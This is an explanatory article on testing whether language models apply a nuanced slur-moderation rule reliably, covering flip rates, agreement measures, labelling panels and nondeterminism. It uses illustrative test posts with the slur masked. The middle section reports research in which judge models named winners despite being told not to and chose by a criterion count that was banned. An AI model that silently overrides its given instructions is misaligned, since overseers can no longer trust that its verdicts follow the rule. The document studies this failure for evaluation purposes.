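# How to test whether a language model applies a nuanced content rule reliably

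## Content rules that need judgement, and what reliable means

Content moderation is the work of deciding which posts to remove from an online platform. A content rule is a platform's written instruction about what it allows or forbids. People have long applied these rules with the help of keyword filters and software that learned from their past decisions. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, are now taking over part of that work. The platform gives the model a rule and a post, and the model returns a verdict, usually "remove" or "allow". Some rules are clear, but others depend on what the writer of a post meant, and finding out whether a model applies those reliably takes careful testing.

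### One word in four posts

Suppose a rule requires removing posts that use a slur as abuse but allows posts that quote, discuss or reclaim it. Members of the targeted group reclaim a slur when they use it in a friendly or proud way. The four example posts below use [slur] in place of the word.

| Post | Text | Verdict under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Insult | Get out of our town, you filthy [slur]. | Remove |
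| Condemnation | A man shouted get out of our town, you filthy [slur] at my sister today. I am ashamed of this place. | Allow |
| History lesson | In the 1920s the local paper printed [slur] in its headlines as if it were the ordinary name for our grandparents. | Allow |
| Birthday greeting | Happy birthday to my favourite [slur], from one [slur] to another. | Allow |

A word list removes every post containing a listed term, so it treats all four posts alike and gets three of them wrong. Taking the term off the list would leave the insult up. Listing longer phrases instead would still remove the post condemning the insult, because it repeats the insult word for word. Lists can also be evaded. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes early keyword filters as effective on exact matches but easy to get round with small alterations.

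Blanket bans on a word have the same problem offline. The philosophy article *How quotation and referential intentions modulate the derogatory force of slur utterances* (2024) describes a case from a Wisconsin school district with a zero-tolerance policy on racial slurs. A Black security guard lost his job for saying a slur while telling a student not to call him by it.

That policy did not distinguish between using a word and mentioning it, as philosophers do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Quotation* (2005) illustrates the difference with two sentences. In "Jim went to Paris", the speaker uses the name to talk about a man, while in "'Jim' has three letters", the speaker mentions the name to talk about the word itself. The insult uses [slur], while the condemnation and the history lesson mention it. Quotation marks don't reliably show the difference, because speech has no obvious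 equivalent, print can use italics instead, and a writer can use and mention words at once, as reporters do when they include someone's phrase in a sentence of their own.

Online, people often leave out the quotation marks that would show they are mentioning words rather than using them. For this reason, Gligorić, Cheng and colleagues (2024) applied the use-mention distinction to moderation in *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech*. They studied counterspeech, meaning posts that answer hateful or false claims and often have to repeat them. They also point out that people mention harmful language less often than they use it, so researchers can easily overlook how a system treats mentions.

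Whether a post uses or mentions a slur does not settle the verdict by itself, though. The birthday greeting and the insult both use the slur, but the rule allows the greeting because of who is speaking and to whom. The post's only hint of this is the phrase "from one [slur] to another". The 2024 article on slurs argues that even a quoted slur can offend, so a platform could reasonably forbid the word outright. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, forbids slurs in ads "in any context" under its *Hateful Conduct* rules for advertising, and a word list could enforce most of that ban.

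For ordinary posts, Meta chose a rule that needs judgement. Under its *Hateful Conduct* standard, Meta removes content that "describes or negatively targets people with slurs". It allows slurs in posts that condemn or report someone else's speech, and it allows people to use slurs to refer to themselves or in an empowering way, provided the speaker's intention is clear. If it is unclear, Meta "may remove" the post. Meta also keeps word lists, but uses them to flag posts for a closer look. *How We Create and Use Market-Specific Slur Lists* (2022) says that Meta's regional teams collect and assess at least 50 pieces of content containing a term before Meta designates it a slur in their market. It also says that the lists come with guidance on permitted uses.

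Even with that guidance, Meta has misapplied the exceptions. The Oversight Board's *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026) describes five posts that Meta took down, then restored after the Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, brought them to its attention. One was a podcast clip in which a Greek drag performer used a slur to refer to themselves. Another was a Hindi video about a nineteenth-century revolutionary, Udaiya Chamar, whose surname is also a caste slur that Dalit communities have reclaimed. In its reply, also titled *Slurs in Positive Context* (2026), Meta accepted that all five removals were errors and said that it allows slurs in posts "highlighting historical realities". The rule's rationale names condemnation, reporting, self-reference and empowerment but does not mention history, so whoever applies the rule has to infer that posts about history are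 allowed too. The Board did not report whether people or software removed the five posts.

### Putting the rule in the prompt

Until recently, software could learn a rule like this only from examples. A platform turned its policy into guidelines, people followed them to label thousands of posts, and engineers used the labels to train a classifier, a program that sorts posts into categories. When the platform changed the rule, it needed new labels and had to retrain the classifier, and relabelling the old posts was often impractical.

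With a language model, the platform can skip those steps. Palla and colleagues at Spotify call this policy-as-prompt. A basic prompt, the text the model receives as input, contains the rule, the post, and a request to say whether the post breaks the rule. A fuller version adds a few sample posts that do and do not break it. Gligorić and colleagues used a minimal version in their tests, in which the prompt defined two classes and the model could answer only with the letter A or B.

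Someone can change the rule by editing a paragraph. But the wording now has to convey everything that thousands of labelled examples used to, and there is no direct way to see whether a model's output follows the rule's intent. Palla and colleagues say that checking this often comes down to comparing the model's decisions with those of people.

In March, Meta (2026) announced in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta's Apps With AI* that over the next few years it would deploy "more advanced AI systems" to enforce its rules and rely less on outside vendors. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that the new tools run on large language models. Meta gave as reasons that the systems work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, compared with about 80 languages previously, and that they adapt quickly to slang and code words.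 Most of the successes it listed concerned scams, impersonation and sexual solicitation, and none concerned slurs. Meta promised to switch only where the systems consistently did better than its existing methods, and to leave the most complex and high-impact decisions to people.

Meta already uses language models for roughly half of the review requests it used to send to people, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarizes Financial Times reporting. Meta planned to raise that share above 90 percent for some types of content by the end of the year.

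In November 2026 Meta employees told the Guardian that Meta's automated content moderation was "a mess". Dupré (2026), in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken*, reported their claims that the systems often miss nuance, particularly outside English, and take down posts that should stay, and that users find it harder than before to get these mistakes corrected. Meta rejected the charge and cited tests in which its systems made fewer mistakes than people. Both accounts can be true. The employees gave impressions without counts, and Meta's figure was an average over all violating content, which can look good even if the systems often misjudge the rare posts that discuss a slur.

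The Oversight Board's co-chairs had raised the same worry from the start. In *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale* (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues), they welcomed the plan's possible benefits but warned that AI systems still struggle with sarcasm, humour and coded language. By October the Board was preparing guidance for the whole industry. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (2026), it asks the public, among other things, to recommend ways to test and audit these systems.

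### Runs, errors and reference labels

The basic unit of any such test is a run, which is one independent call to the model with a given prompt and post. Two runs with identical input can produce different verdicts, partly because of a setting called temperature.

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Suppose the model gives "remove" a probability of 70 percent and "allow" 30 percent for the birthday greeting. At temperature 1, which Gligorić and colleagues used, the software chooses with those probabilities, so about three runs in ten end in "allow". At temperature 0.5, the probabilities become roughly 84 and 16 percent. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most likely token, which here is "remove", the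 wrong answer. Lowering the temperature would therefore make the model more consistent on this post but wrong more often.

The flip rate measures this unsteadiness as the share of runs on one post that differ from the most common verdict. If ten runs on the greeting give seven removals and three approvals, the flip rate is 30 percent, whichever verdict is right.

A tester needs reference labels to judge whether a model's verdicts are right or wrong. A reference label is the verdict that qualified people have settled on for a test post. A past moderation decision does not automatically qualify. Meta first decided to remove the Udaiya Chamar video, then decided after a second look to allow it, and only the second decision could serve as a reference label. According to The Decoder, Meta's models learn from the past decisions of human reviewers. A model that reproduced those decisions perfectly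 would also reproduce the reviewers' mistakes.

Judged against reference labels, a model can make two kinds of error. It can take down a post that the rule allows (a false removal), as happened to the five restored posts, or leave up a post that the rule forbids (a missed violation). Meta's *Reported AI-Generated Image of Jewish Man With the Devil* (2026) records a missed violation. Meta first left up an image whose caption accused Jewish people of blackmailing politicians and the media, then removed it after the Oversight Board intervened.

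Testers have to count the two errors separately. The false removal rate is the share of allowed posts that the system removes, and the missed violation rate is the share of forbidden posts that it leaves up. On the four posts above, a system that removes everything has a missed violation rate of zero and a false removal rate of 100 percent. A single accuracy score would combine the two errors, so the same system would score fairly well on a test set made up mostly of insults.

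### Steady verdicts and right verdicts

In everyday speech, a reliable moderator is one who gets things right. Measurement specialists divide this into reliability and validity. Reliability is how consistent the verdicts are across changes that shouldn't matter, such as a new run or a reworded prompt. Validity is how closely the verdicts follow what the rule means.

A model that returns "allow" for the history lesson in six runs and "remove" in four has a reliability problem. Its most common verdict is correct, but whether a given user's post stays up is close to chance. A second model removes the history lesson, the condemnation, the greeting and the insult in all ten runs of each. Over those forty runs, its flip rate is zero and its self-agreement, meaning how far its verdicts match when it judges the same posts again under the same conditions, is perfect. But it is wrong about three of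 the four posts, because it removes posts for containing a particular word, whether or not they are abusive. This model is reliable without being valid. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) also warns about this combination in models that grade other systems' answers.

Validity can also fail less visibly. A model might judge posts only by their punctuation, allowing a slur inside quotation marks and removing it otherwise. If every insult in the test set lacks quotation marks and every condemnation has them, the model's verdicts will match the reference labels on every run. But the model will wrongly allow a post that calls the new neighbours "[slur]s" in sneering quotation marks, and wrongly remove the condemnation in the table, whose writer left the marks out. Neither repeated runs nor a high score on that test set would reveal that the verdicts don't depend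 on the rule.

### Agreement beyond chance

Much of the evidence on both reliability and validity is agreement between two sets of verdicts, which may come from two people, two runs of one model, or a model and the reference labels. The obvious measure is the percentage of posts on which the two sets match. In moderation that percentage is misleadingly high because most posts break no rule, so two raters who nearly always answer "allow" will match most of the time, however they judge the hard cases.

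Cohen's kappa corrects for this. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to measures of agreement, gives the formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the raters would be expected to match if each assigned verdicts at random, at that rater's own usual rates. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance.

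Suppose two raters each judge 100 posts, and each allows 95 and removes 5. By chance, they would both allow 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of posts and both remove 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25 percent, for a total of 90.5 percent agreement. If they actually agree on 90 posts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905), or about −0.05, which is slightly worse than chance. Since each rater removed five posts, agreement on exactly 90 means that they never removed the same post. If they had agreed on four of their five removals, raw agreement would have risen only to 98 percent, but kappa would have risen to 0.79.

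That jump also shows a weakness of kappa. When removals are rare, a few posts can change it greatly, and James notes that it can be low even where raw agreement is high. It therefore makes sense to publish the raw percentage and the number of shared removals next to it. Between two runs of one model, kappa measures only self-agreement, so two runs that both wrongly remove the birthday greeting still count as agreeing. Only a comparison with reference labels gives evidence of validity, and only as far as those labels are sound. Low agreement between people can result from careless work, but it may also reflect indeterminate cases, which are posts where the rule, fairly read, supports more than one verdict.

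Cohen's kappa compares exactly two raters. Krippendorff's alpha handles any number and allows for missing data. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which is calculated from all raters' pooled verdicts rather than from each rater's separate verdict rates. Alpha is also about −0.05 for the two raters with no removal in common. It suits a test in which a model judges every post ten times and some runs return no usable verdict.

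## Writing the rule and settling the right answers

A tester can call a verdict wrong only if the rule settles the case. Suppose an account with no profile posts "Love you, you mad [slur]". A rule that allows reclaimed use protects this post if the writer belongs to the targeted group, but nothing in the post shows whether they do. One model might remove it in all ten runs, and another might allow it in all ten. Both would have a flip rate of zero, and neither would be wrong, because the rule does not cover posts whose writer is unknown. Each model would only be filling that gap consistently in its own way. Testing therefore starts with the text of the rule, before anyone runs a model.

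Rules can leave a lot of room for interpretation. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) took 56 principles from the "constitution" that Anthropic had published for its Claude models and turned each into a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity." Five openly available models then judged whether a chatbot's replies in a set of real conversations complied with each requirement. For 20 of the 56 rules, at least one model disagreed with the others on more than half of the conversations. For a rule about desiring only humanity's benefit, the share was over 85 percent. A slur rule is much narrower, so it should leave fewer cases open to interpretation.

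The same researchers tested how models interpret a rule when they aren't told how to read it. They told each model to read a rule narrowly, sticking to its wording, and then broadly, following its purpose. For the conversations where the two instructions produced opposite verdicts, they checked which verdict matched the one the model gave without any instruction. All five models leaned towards the broad reading on average, but most leaned towards the narrow reading on a rule against toxicity, racism and sexism. A platform therefore can't infer how a model will read one rule from how it reads another.

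### The example rule

In full, the example rule reads:

1. Remove a post that directs [slur] at a person or group.
2. Allow a post that quotes [slur] or reports that someone else used it.
3. Allow a post that discusses the word's history or meaning.
4. Allow reclaimed use, meaning friendly or proud use by a member of the group that the word targets.
5. Clauses 2, 3 and 4 override clause 1, but they do not protect a writer who also uses [slur] to abuse someone, or who quotes or discusses it in order to do so.

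Without clause 5, the other clauses conflict. The birthday greeting ("from one [slur] to another") directs the word at a friend, so clause 1 would remove it, but clause 4 would allow it. The post "He called my sister a [slur], but he's the real [slur]" reports someone else's use of the word, then uses it against him. Under clause 5, the greeting stays up and the post about the sister is removed.

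When a rule lacks a clause like this, a model may apply its own ranking without stating it. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, use the term "silent value completion" for giving a definite verdict without stating the extra assumption it depends on. They studied models that compare two short answers on five pass-or-fail criteria, such as correctness and concision. If each answer passes a criterion that the other fails, the criteria alone don't determine which answer is better.

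In their most controlled test, Pan and colleagues gave the models the result for each criterion. They told the models to return "underdetermined" for every conflict, and not to invent weights or count which answer won more criteria. Six open models, running without step-by-step reasoning, handled every pair without a conflict correctly, but they named a winner in 9 to 81 percent of the 1,345 pairs with a conflict, depending on the model. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, there were 577 instances in which a model picked the same answer both times. That answer was always the one that won more criteria, although the instructions had banned choosing by that count.

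Reasoning nearly eliminated that failure. In a related test of three models with reasoning switched on, the researchers found 2 violations in 9,720 judgements. But reasoning can't supply a ranking that the rule's writers left out. OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol judged 200 conflicting pairs in both orders, this time from the answers themselves. When the prompt explained how to treat conflicts, the model named a winner in none of the 400 judgements. When the prompt did not, it named a winner in 176, and in 119 of those it did not state the assumption it had relied on. The output format also changed between the two prompts, so the missing instruction may not explain the whole difference. Comparing two answers is also a different task from judging one post, but the slur rule has the same structure, with one clause favouring removal and another favouring allowing the post.

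Even with a complete rule, the model must also judge the facts. GPT-6.1-sol had the explicit rule but still named a winner in 16 of 45 judgements on pairs where four human raters all saw the same conflict, because it scored the individual criteria differently from the raters. Similarly, a model could apply clause 5 faithfully and still remove a condemnation because it mistook who was speaking.

The example rule still doesn't settle how to judge "Love you, you mad [slur]". Clause 4 depends on who the writer is, and no clause covers a post that doesn't reveal it. Meta's wording for unclear intentions, that it "may remove" the post, would not settle it either, because that wording permits both verdicts.

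### A test set of 240 posts

The test set for this rule contains 40 posts of each of six kinds.

| Kind | Example | Intended verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Abuse | Nobody wants you here, [slur]. | Remove |
| Condemning quotation | The coach called a twelve-year-old a [slur] and the club did nothing. | Allow |
| Historical discussion | Until the 1950s the town map showed this street as [slur] Row. | Allow |
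| Reclaimed use | Proud [slur], third generation, and our choir sings on Friday. | Allow |
| Abuse disguised as quotation | As grandad used to say, "never trust a [slur]". Looking at you, Sam. | Remove |
| Borderline | Love you, you mad [slur]. | Left to the labellers |

The equal numbers are artificial. A random sample of a platform's posts would contain few slurs, and fewer still in discussions of history, so the tester would learn almost nothing about how a model handles those posts. With 40 posts of each kind, the tester can see which kinds a model tends to get wrong, but cannot tell how many errors it would make in a day of ordinary traffic.

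Suppose 40 borderline posts have no settled verdict and the other 200 do. Under the rule, 80 of those 200 should be removed and 120 allowed. A word list would remove all 200 and be right 40 percent of the time, while a system that allowed everything would be right 60 percent of the time. Neither applies the rule, so a model's accuracy should be reported alongside both figures.

The posts within each kind should differ in ways that the rule ignores. About half of the condemning quotations should have no quotation marks, as in the post about the coach, and about half of the disguised abuse should have them. A model that relies on punctuation will then fail on both kinds. Length, topic and spelling should also vary. Posts adapted from real ones, with the identifying details changed, are better than invented ones, because people who invent examples of reclaimed use can easily make the speaker's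 identity clearer than real users do.

It also helps to write a separate batch of practice posts, so the rule's writers can look for gaps before they finalize the wording. If they revise the rule to suit the test posts, the test will overstate how well the rule works. He et al. likewise kept the conversations they used for rewriting rules separate from the 5,000 on which they measured the result.

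### Labelling the posts

The usual check on labels is whether the people who assign them agree. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) draws on a review of 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviews with ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. It argues that agreement is evidence of reliability but not of validity, because labellers can all misunderstand a concept in the same way. Five people who know "Chamar" only as an insult might unanimously mark the video about Udaiya Chamar as a violation. The panel therefore needs people who know the language and how the targeted group uses the word, which in practice means including members of that group.

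Five labellers is a manageable panel for 240 posts. Each works alone with the rule and the post, and does not see which kind the post belongs to, what the others chose or what any model returned. For every post, each labeller answers three questions:

- Which verdicts could the rule, fairly read, support: remove, allow or both?
- If you had to choose one, which would it be?
- Which clause, and which words in the post, led you there?

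Labellers' written reasons matter even when their labels match. Four labellers might allow the post about the coach because it reports someone else's words, and the fifth because it doesn't name the coach. The fifth labeller chose the right label for a reason that isn't in the rule, and would mislabel a similar post that named the coach.

An adjudicator who did not label the posts then reads every post on which the labellers disagreed, works out why, and also reads a sample of the unanimous ones. Harvey and colleagues distinguish five sources of labelling problems (error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and annotator identity) and argue that they call for different remedies. All five can occur with the slur rule. A labeller who overlooked the phrase "from one [slur] to another" has made an error, which the adjudicator can correct. Two labellers may differ over whether a writer "directs"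 a slur at someone who is absent, because clause 1 is ambiguous, and the rule's writers should fix it. "Love you, you mad [slur]" leaves out a fact the labellers need, so a correct label is impossible without more information or another clause. People can also understand the rule and the post and still disagree about whether a joke is friendly, which is subjectivity. If their answers follow their own backgrounds, the source is annotator identity, and a different panel would have produced a different label.

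A majority vote would hide all of this, because a three-to-two vote produces a label without showing that the rule decides the case. The adjudicator should record "remove" or "allow" only when the verdict follows from the rule and the post, and should write down how it follows. Every other post should be marked indeterminate and kept with the labellers' votes and reasons. Some posts in the borderline group will turn out to have a clear answer, and some that their authors thought were clear will turn out to be indeterminate.

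Only posts with a settled label count towards the false removal and missed violation rates. The tester reports the indeterminate posts separately, along with the share of them the model removed, because leaving them out would hide how the model treats the people who write such posts. If a clause in the rule later changes, the labellers must revisit every post the change affects, and the posts that prompted the change need replacing.

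### Posts with more than one right answer

The labelling form has a "both" option for posts where either verdict seems reasonable. Without it, a vote of three for "allow" and two for "remove" could arise in two ways. Three labellers may think the rule clearly allows the post while two think it clearly forbids it, which points to a dispute about the rule. Or all five may think either verdict is reasonable and have simply picked one, which points to a gap in the rule.

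Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, examined how this affects tests of models that rate text. They prove that, under their model of how people rate, nobody can infer a person's "response set" (all the ratings that person considers reasonable) from forced choices unless the instructions cover what to do when several ratings fit. Adding a "maybe" option is enough, provided the instructions define it as the answer to give when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.

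They then measured how much the lost information matters when choosing a model. They ran eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks, including one on toxic comments, and sampled each model ten times per item under both kinds of instruction. The datasets contained only forced-choice human ratings, so the researchers had to simulate the raters' response sets. They assumed that some fraction of the raters who answered "not toxic" would also have accepted "toxic", and varied that fraction across the range they had observed in the models.

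The standard agreement measures often selected the wrong model when people and models resolved open cases differently. On the toxicity task, Mistral Small came closest to the decisions derived from the human response sets but ranked seventh of eight on forced choices. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first on forced choices but was 30 percent less consistent with the human decisions than Mistral Small. Another calculation in the paper, which assumes a fraction of 0.3, gives 34.5 percent. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, which covers nine models, reports a loss of up to 31 percent across all 11 tasks.

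These percentages depend on the simulated response sets, and the models are now old, but the problem remains with newer ones. If a platform uses majority labels to compare two models on the borderline posts, it favors whichever model happens to break ties as the panel did. Guerdan and colleagues found that collecting both kinds of answer for just 100 items recovered most of the benefit of having response sets for every item. With only 240 posts, the panel can give both kinds of answer for every post.

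### Closing the gaps in a rule

Many people who write moderation policy would treat a post that fits both verdicts as a sign that the rule is unfinished. Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) make this case most directly in *CoPE*, which presents a small language model that labels posts under whatever policy the user supplies. They point out that large platforms mostly don't let frontline reviewers use discretion, because so many reviewers have to reach the same result. Platforms therefore aim for "black and white codes" that leave as little as possible to personal judgement.

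Each policy they wrote defines the harm and lists violations, exceptions and some borderline examples. They required each policy to be clear enough that independent readers' decisions would match with an F1 score of at least 0.9. For two readers, F1 is twice the number of posts that both remove, divided by the total of their separate removals. If each removes 50 posts and 45 are the same, F1 is 90/100, or 0.9.

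They used a procedure they call Binocular Labeling to find unclear wording. They drafted a policy and had a language model reword it without changing its meaning. An automated labelling tool then judged the same posts under both versions. Staff reviewed only the posts whose labels differed and revised the draft where the wording had caused the difference. They repeated the process until the two sets of labels reached an F1 above 0.9.

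This method finds gaps with little effort, and it would work on the slur rule. However, it cannot catch a misreading that persists after the paraphrase, because nobody looks at the posts where the labels match. The score in this loop also measures how stable one tool is under rewording, not agreement between people.

A bigger difficulty is that clauses 4 and 5 of the slur rule require labellers to infer the writer's intentions, and Chakrabarti and colleagues deliberately avoided criteria of that kind. To meet their standard, clause 4 might have to read "Allow friendly or proud use if the post states that the writer belongs to the group." Labellers would then all agree to remove "Love you, you mad [slur]", but the platform would also remove many greetings between friends who already know that the writer belongs to the group. Chakrabarti and colleagues concede that highly subjective categories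 may not reach the 0.9 threshold. CoPE's F1 against their reference labels was 0.91 for hate speech and only 0.73 for harassment, and they could not tell whether faulty data or the difficulty of the subject explained the lower score.

He and colleagues tested two ways of reducing disagreement, borrowing from how courts and agencies deal with unclear laws. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for two possible verdicts is 0 when all the models agree and 1 when they split evenly. One approach left the rule alone and added an instruction on how to read it. They wrote 12 such instructions, most modelled on the principles courts use to interpret statutes, and tried them on the five rules that had divided their five models most. Across 5,000 conversations, entropy was highest or nearly highest for all five rules when the models were given no instruction. Which instructions helped depended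 on the rule. Many helped with a rule against making assumptions about the user, but few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other approach was to rewrite the rule. One model judged each conversation under all 12 instructions to simulate 12 readers with different habits. A smaller model then searched for wording on which the 12 verdicts agreed. For the five rules these simulated readers had disagreed on most, entropy on the 5,000 conversations fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10. Seven people compared the old and new wordings, and most saw no substantial change in meaning in the revisions the researchers selected.

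One of those revisions still changed the rule's meaning. The original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture and slavery, while the new one only forbids promoting or condoning them. A neutral encyclopedia entry on torture arguably breaks the original but clearly satisfies the revision. Entropy on this rule fell from 0.265 to 0.027, and part of the drop may have come from making the rule easier to satisfy. In an extreme case, replacing the example rule with "Remove every post containing [slur]" would leave nothing to interpret but would abandon the rule's purpose. He and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not guarantee that a rule still reflects what its writers intended.

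After a rewrite, the panel can label the 240 posts again under the new wording to check whether the rule has changed. If the authors have only clarified it, some indeterminate posts will gain a settled label and the labels already settled will stay the same. If settled labels change, the authors have made a new rule and should decide whether they want it.

### Whether disagreement should disappear

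Other researchers think labels should often record disagreement between raters. Guerdan and colleagues describe a "perspectivist turn" in language research, whose supporters treat this disagreement as information to preserve. On this view, if labellers from the targeted group read a post as affectionate and the others read it as hostile, a single label loses the panel's most useful finding.

Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026), in *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, extend this into an objection to leaving such terms to models at all. They define ambiguity collapse as what happens when a model meets a term with several legitimate meanings and settles on one, bypassing the ways people normally argue over meaning. People and institutions also settle meanings, but they think models differ because one system applies its reading to an enormous number of cases, users tend to take its output as final,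 and there is usually no identifiable person to challenge and no procedure for appeal.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues apply this argument to He and colleagues, who they say treat disagreement between models as noise. They reply that if models disagree in 85 percent of conversations about what benefits humanity, applying the rule requires a moral choice on which reasonable people differ. Getting the models to agree would make that choice harder to notice without removing it. Better definitions wouldn't remove the problem entirely either. A definition can establish which meaning of "harmful" a platform intends, but some posts will still fall near the boundary. The same is true of "friendly" in clause 4.

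A platform can reasonably reply that it must either leave a post up or take it down, and that if the rule doesn't settle which, the model's habits will. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models must often pick a single reading to be useful. If the platform adds a sentence to the rule about writers whose identity is unknown, the platform makes that decision instead of the model. Users can then read the sentence, object to it and press for a change. Two people who post the same greeting also have a fair claim to the same verdict, which they won't get if each case depends on a fresh interpretation. Stricter wording can therefore answer much of the complaint about accountability. Gur-Arieh and colleagues also recommend a process described by Willner, one of CoPE's developers, in which a post that gets inconsistent verdicts under paraphrased policies goes back to the people who write the policy.

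The reply is weaker on who gets to write the sentence. A policy team with no members of the targeted group could define reclaimed use clearly and publicly and still get it wrong. Willner's process also relies on inconsistent verdicts to reveal problems. If a model labels "Love you, you mad [slur]" as abuse under every paraphrase, the post never reaches the policy team, even if many people would have read it as affection. So the panel has to decide which posts are indeterminate before anyone looks at the models' verdicts.

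## Why the same question gets different answers

A model may remove the birthday greeting ("from one [slur] to another") in seven runs of the same prompt and allow it in three. The variation comes from how the model produces text and from the computers it runs on.

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, writes the flip rate as a formula for models that compare two answers, and it works equally well for verdicts on posts:

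flip rate = 1 − (runs with the most common verdict / all runs)

With only two verdicts, the flip rate cannot exceed 50 percent. It can go higher if the tester counts a third outcome, such as a reply with no usable verdict. For example, four removals, three approvals and three unusable replies give a flip rate of 60 percent.

The flip rate is usually lower than the chance that two runs disagree. If a model removes a post in 70 percent of runs and allows it in the rest, two runs will disagree 42 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7). Some studies report the flip rate and others report the chance of disagreement, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

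### Chance in the choice of tokens

Before choosing a token, the model gives every candidate a score. The software turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax, in which T is the temperature:

probability of a token = e^(its score / T) / (the sum of e^(score / T) over all tokens)

If "remove" and "allow" are the only likely answers, their probabilities at a given temperature depend only on the gap between their scores. For the greeting, the 70 percent probability of "remove" at temperature 1 corresponds to a gap of 0.85. Halving the temperature has the same effect as doubling the gap, so the probability rises to 84 percent at temperature 0.5.

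When the prompt asks for a single word or letter, the random choice of that word or letter decides the verdict. Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) tested roughly this situation in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*. They asked open models each multiple-choice question ten times and let them produce only a few tokens, enough for the letter of the answer. They counted a model as consistent on a question if at least nine of its ten answers matched. The small Llama 3 8B Instruct was consistent on 79 percent of general-knowledge questions at temperature 0.3 but on only 50 percent at temperature 1. The larger Llama 3.3 70B was consistent on 98 percent and 94 percent, presumably because it puts most of its probability on one letter.

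Some of the larger model's consistent answers were wrong. At temperature 0.3, it gave the same wrong answer at least nine times on 18 percent of all the questions.

### How one word in the reasoning changes the verdict

Many models write out their reasoning before they give a verdict. They predict each token from the text so far, including what they have just written, so a small early difference can affect everything after it. On the greeting, one run might begin "The writer uses the word for a friend and for themselves", then apply clause 4 of the rule and allow the post. Another might begin "The post directs a slur at a person", then apply clause 1 and remove it. By the time either run reaches the verdict, the reasoning has left little doubt about it, so the verdict depends mostly on random differences many tokens earlier.

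A longer text has more tokens that could change. If each token has a 0.3 percent chance of changing, independently of the others, the chance of at least one change in 200 tokens is 1 − 0.997^200, or about 45 percent. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, found a similar rate in written solutions to school maths problems. At temperature zero, 53.8 percent of a model's solutions differed in at least one token depending on whether the computer processed the problem alone or in a group of 32. Many of those differences would have left the final answer the same, so the share of changed answers must have been lower.

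A tester could reduce this exposure by asking the model for only a verdict, but the model may then apply the rule less well. In tests by Pan and colleagues, written reasoning nearly eliminated one kind of rule-breaking.

Reasoning can also make the verdict at temperature zero differ from the model's most common verdict. Suppose the model has three ways to begin its reasoning on the greeting, with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 percent. The first always leads to "remove", and the other two always lead to "allow". At temperature 1 the model allows the post in 60 percent of runs. At temperature zero it always takes the first opening and removes the post. This mismatch cannot occur when a model answers with one of two words without reasoning, because the likelier word is also its most common verdict.

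### Rounding differences at temperature zero

Identical requests often produce different text even at temperature 0, which removes chance from the choice of tokens. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's documentation that at this setting "results will not be fully deterministic".

The best-known explanation is *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, which Horace He wrote for the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025. It starts from the fact that computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits. Suppose a computer keeps three digits and adds 1,230, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,230 + 4, it gets 1,234 and rounds to 1,230, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,230 + 8 = 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240. A language model adds long lists of numbers to produce each score, so the order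 of the additions can change the score's last digits.

The order of the additions changes with the number of requests that a server handles together. Servers group requests from different users into batches to save time, and the software divides up the additions differently for batches of different sizes. The greeting might share a batch with thirty other requests at a busy moment and with three a minute later. The content of those requests doesn't affect the greeting's verdict, but their number affects the rounding, and the tester can neither see nor control that number. Many engineers attributed the changing order to the graphics chips (GPUs) that run these models, which do many calculations in parallel and might finish them in a different order each time. That doesn't fully explain the changes, because when Thinking Machines repeated the same large multiplication 1,000 times on a GPU,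 the result was exactly the same each time.

Thinking Machines sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the open model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. The model produced 80 distinct texts, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight gave it as "New York City". The company then replaced the software's calculation routines with versions that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, and the model produced 1,000 identical texts.

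The fix slows the model down. In a speed test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short texts took 42 seconds with the improved version of the fix and 26 seconds without it. A platform that runs its own model can decide whether to accept the slowdown. A platform that buys access to someone else's model usually can't, because providers do not guarantee identical output, according to Didenko and colleagues.

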